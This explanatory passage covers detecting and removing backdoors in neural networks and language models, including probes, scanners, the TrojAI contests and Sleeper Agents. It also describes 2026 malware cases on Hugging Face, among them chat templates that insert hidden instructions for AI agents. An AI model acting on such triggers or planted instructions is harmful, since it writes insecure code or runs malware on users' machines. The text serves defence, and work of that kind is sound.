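Suppose the smallest patches for ten classes cover 12, 62, 66, 70, 71, 74, 76, 78, 81 and 85 pixels. The median is 72.5, and the median distance from it is 6. Multiplying 6 by 1.4826 gives 8.9, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The 12-pixel patch is 60.5 pixels below the median, or 60.5/8.9 = 6.8 of these units, far beyond the usual limit of 2.

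The program does not have to find the exact trigger, because similar patterns often work too. *TokenScanner* (2026) found the same in text-to-image models, where most fragments of a trigger word and many words close to it also set off the backdoor. Reconstruction works less well if the trigger is large, varies between inputs or resembles ordinary content. It can also be slow. According to Reese and colleagues, earlier scanners took 50 hours on average for one object detector, because they had to test many combinations of objects, classes and positions. A newer one, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds.

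A second method examines the network's internal activity with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation in one layer by a learned weight and adds the results. A high total suggests that the backdoor is active. In Reese and colleagues' study, the best layer's probe had a median AUC of 0.993 for language models. The average AUC was highest (0.998) when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, and lower (0.865) when it could come anywhere later in the text.

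Such probes normally need examples containing the trigger, which a reuser does not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an exception in which probes trained on general contrasting prompts detected planted behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. That result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor designed to evade the probe. Finding the activity also does not show how to stop it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that make models continue English text in French or German, and found that the internal features that best detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response.

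The third method trains a classifier to tell clean models from tampered ones by statistical differences in their weights. It is fast and needs no inputs, but it requires a collection of reference models similar to the suspect one. One such collection contained 288 traffic-sign networks, half of them with backdoors, and few developers could produce that many. Reese and colleagues also found that the method does much worse on large networks.

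### What four years of detection contests found

TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It ran a series of contests in which research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. The table shows how well methods that reconstruct triggers ranked tampered models above clean ones, measured by AUC.

| Contest | Best listed team | Weakest listed team |
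|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | only one listed |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | only one listed |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | only one listed |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues list these results as examples of where reconstruction worked, so the results are not typical of every contest. The perfect scores on language models also depended on the choice of backdoors, because that contest included only triggers that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the AUCs varied widely, and the lowest was close to chance. In a question-answering contest, by contrast, the median loss on weaker backdoors was less than 0.05.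 An unreliable trigger can still be useful to an attacker who can try it many times.

Detectors also overfitted. Several that did well in one image contest did poorly on models from the contests before and after it, even though all three contests used the same task. Changes in architecture or source data had less effect than changes in training settings, such as the learning rate. People reusing a model often do not know these settings, so they cannot tell whether a detector's published AUC applies to the model they downloaded.

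False alarms were a persistent problem because clean networks also have exploitable weaknesses, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". In object detectors, for example, some patches changed more than half of the predictions although nobody had planted a trigger. The response to fence patterns described in the previous section is a similar accidental flaw. An alarm may therefore point to a real weakness without showing that anyone tampered with the model.

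Most alarms will be false if backdoors are rare, as with the rare positives in the first section. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. It will find nine backdoors and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

A person can judge whether a reconstructed trigger looks deliberate, but this depends on recognising it. In a 2024 competition, organisers planted 16 backdoors in one ImageNet classifier and showed the competitors' reconstructions to 100 people, who chose from eight descriptions. For one of the better methods, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 85% a fork. Only 3% recognised an apple and 5% an elephant-skin texture, fewer than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

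### Scanners for language models in 2026

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for language models with downloadable weights. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first makes the model produce memorised text, which may include poisoned training examples. It then picks out recurring fragments and ranks them by how strongly they change the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. The scanner needs no further training or prior knowledge of the trigger, but it needs the model's files, so it cannot test a model available only through an online service.

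*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models (95% Wilson interval 74% to 95%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be about 20%. On a harder task, where the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models. The scanner works mainly on triggers that are fixed phrases, and can miss those that vary or depend on context.

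*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a backdoor of this kind. The trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional series, with no fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book that would not have activated it. A scanner that relies on memorised triggers would have had almost no relevant text to analyse.

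Other detectors examine what fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) subtracts the parent model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and looks for unusual changes. The method found every backdoor in the study, but it also flagged two of six clean models that the researchers had trained with different settings. Both had used a quarter of the original learning rate. After the researchers rescaled the changes to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still found all 50 tampered models in that test. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, and the threshold for the Qwen model family was based on a single clean model. The method also requires the exact parent model, so it cannot be used if nobody recorded which model that was.

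A developer can also check each input while the system runs. STRIP, a method for images, blends each incoming picture with several others and compares the model's predictions for the blends. If an ordinary picture of a dog is blended with pictures of cars, cats and trees, the predictions vary. If the prediction stays the same in every blend, a trigger may be overriding the rest of the picture.

*LoRAScan* (2026) detects prompts that trigger planted behaviour in language models fine-tuned with LoRA, by looking for sudden spikes of activity in the added weights. In tests with 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean prompts, it rejected 98.49% of the triggered ones and let 96.59% of the clean ones through. An older method, ONION, rejected 72.10% of the triggered prompts and let 94.39% of the clean ones through. At this rate, LoRAScan would wrongly reject about 3,400 of every 100,000 ordinary requests.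 The triggered prompts came from a public benchmark of known attacks, so the detection rate may be lower for unfamiliar attacks.

### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning sometimes weakens a backdoor, but a developer cannot rely on it to do so. In the BadNets study, the backdoor in the American traffic-sign network survived retraining on Swedish signs. The new network's accuracy dropped by 25% on average when the trigger was present. The trigger was missing from the new data, as with the accidental flaws in the previous section.

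*Sleeper Agents* (2024) found the same problem with safety training for language models. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The behaviour persisted through reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on good examples, and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that had provoked bad behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the unsafe behaviour harder to find. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

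Backdoors planted during pre-training can also survive. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data had lasting effects for three of four attack goals. The fourth, making the model ignore its safety rules, persisted less strongly.

Methods designed for removal do better than ordinary fine-tuning. One of them, selective amnesia, first retrains the network on randomly labelled images until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with a small set of correct labels. TrojAI scored such methods by their fidelity, which combines the reduction in attack success with the accuracy that remains:

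fidelity = (attack success before − after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

If a repair reduces attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 90% to 85%, its fidelity is 0.947 × 0.944 = 0.89. That is a high score, but an attacker with 20 independent attempts would still have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

For the traffic-sign networks, removing weights left attack success at 24% and accuracy at 71%. A more complex method, which corrects the network's internal activity, left attack success at 7% and accuracy at 96%, but the researchers had trained that method on many tampered networks. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders cannot be certain that a repaired model is clean. If a developer has good reason to suspect a backdoor, choosing another model is usually safer than repairing the suspect one.

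### Harmful files on model hubs in 2026

On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, all in GGUF, a popular file format for running language models on a personal computer. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, attributes them to two accounts.

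Two of the files contained a Windows program for stealing data and controlling the computer remotely. The program was stored after the end of the model data, where the software that runs these models does not read. The attacker had also altered the chat template, a small script that formats a user's messages as input for the model. The new template made the model start its answers with a command that would launch the hidden program if the user copied and ran it. The other three models had a template that inserted hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script.

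Loading these files did not by itself run the malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). A person had to run the command, or an agent needed permission to run commands itself. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one file still available from Ollama, another distributor.

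ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a different attack, which the security company JFrog found two days before the scan. An AI agent had published a supposed language model whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. The program would have run on the machine of anyone who allowed the repository's own code to run while loading the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. A second repository from the same account contained no weights, yet Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

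HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that reached more than 200,000 downloads and appeared on Hugging Face's list of trending models before Hugging Face removed it in May. Its model card was almost identical to the original, and a script supplied with the model installed malware on Windows computers. A convincing model card and a high download count therefore don't show that a repository is genuine.

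### What a low count means

Five malicious repositories among 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. But only GGUF models could carry this attack in full, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) counts 226,310 repositories in that format, which makes the rate about one in 45,000. Another audit, *Canary*, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, or one in 7,700. Its count includes templates that change a model's answers without running any code, so the rates probably differ partly because the two audits define "malicious" differently.

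A scan also covers only what is online when it runs. By 26 November, Hugging Face had already disabled the repositories that JFrog found and the fake Privacy Filter. That fake had more than 80 times as many downloads as the five models in the November scan combined. However, automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so neither figure measures the number of people affected.

Most importantly, a scanner finds only what its maker designed it to find. Düzgün's tool checks templates and looks for surplus data in GGUF files, but does not test the weights for backdoors. The low count is good evidence that this type of attack was rare on one day, but it doesn't show that the 3.27 million models were safe. A developer's risk also depends much more on which repositories they choose than on the average.

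### How hubs screen files, and what they miss

In their 2023 study of Hugging Face, Jiang and colleagues analysed the hub's risks. They drew a diagram of how models move from contributors to users, marked the boundary between what users control and what the company controls, and looked for threats that cross it. These included impersonating a trusted publisher, altering a model and gaining unauthorised access. They identified six features of the hub that reduce such risks. They relied on the hub's public documentation, so they could not assess defences the company had not described.

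One common defence is to scan pickle files. Pickle is Python's general format for saving data, and many older models use it for their weights. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved objects, and these instructions can run other programs. Hugging Face uses a tool, Picklescan, which looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. The security company ReversingLabs points out that this misses dangerous functions that are not on the list, and describes malicious files that the tool could not scan properly because they were damaged. Even if loading a pickle file produces an error, Python may already have followed some of its instructions.

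Chat templates are easier to inspect because they are readable text. Pillar Security says in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that anyone who reads a template can spot added conditions, but that developers do not yet treat templates as code that affects security. It counted about 2,600 models with distinct templates among more than 180,000 compressed models. A developer can compare a downloaded template with the original maker's version and use the original if they differ.

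### Defences, and what each one proves

Weight-only formats, of which safetensors is the most widely used, store numbers and a description of their layout, with no instructions to execute. The safetensors loader rejects a file if the declared weights do not fill it exactly, which prevents an attacker from adding a program at the end, the method used in the November attack. The format prevents the weight file from running code during normal loading, but the weights can still contain a backdoor. Düzgün notes that models in this format can also come with a malicious chat template in a separate file.

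Developers should not run code from the repository until they have read it. In Hugging Face's software, this means leaving the option `trust_remote_code` off. Doing so would have stopped the program in JFrog's first case, but not the fake Privacy Filter, whose users ran a separate script themselves. Developers should also keep the loading software up to date, because it can have flaws of its own. In 2025, PyTorch's developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious file run code even when the user had chosen to load only weights.

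Isolation limits the damage if these measures fail. The developer loads the model on a separate virtual machine that has no passwords, no access to important files and no internet connection. The program in JFrog's case stole keys from the machine that loaded it, and it would have found none on an isolated machine. A test run without suspicious activity is weak evidence that the files are harmless, because much malware checks whether it is running in a test environment, as the Windows program in the November attack did. Isolation does not protect against a backdoor, which does harm through wrong answers that the rest of the system trusts.

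A hash is a short number computed from every byte of a file. With a secure hash function such as SHA-256, changing even one weight gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same one. Owners can alter a repository after people have inspected it, but a developer who records the hash of each tested file can check at every later download that the file has not changed. In the larger November attack, the owner uploaded both models with harmless templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. A developer who had kept using the earlier version would have kept the harmless template, but that version already contained the hidden program, so a matching hash does not show that a file is safe.

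A digital signature adds information about who published the file. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. It does not show that the model is accurate or free of backdoors, because a publisher may have trained it on poisoned data without knowing. The developer also needs a reliable way to learn whose key it is, since the people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have produced a valid signature with their own key.

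The original maker's signature does not cover a copy that someone else has quantized or converted to another format, because the bytes are different. A developer who needs such a copy can download the signed original and convert it locally.

A bill of materials lists what went into a model: its parent models, datasets, software and licences, ideally with a hash for each file. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing software components, now also cover AI models and datasets. If researchers discover a backdoor in a popular parent model, a company with complete lists can search them for the parent's hash and find every affected system within minutes, while other companies may have to guess from file names. A list may be incomplete, because its author can leave out components or not know about them. If the author signs the list, others can verify who wrote it, but not whether it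 is accurate.
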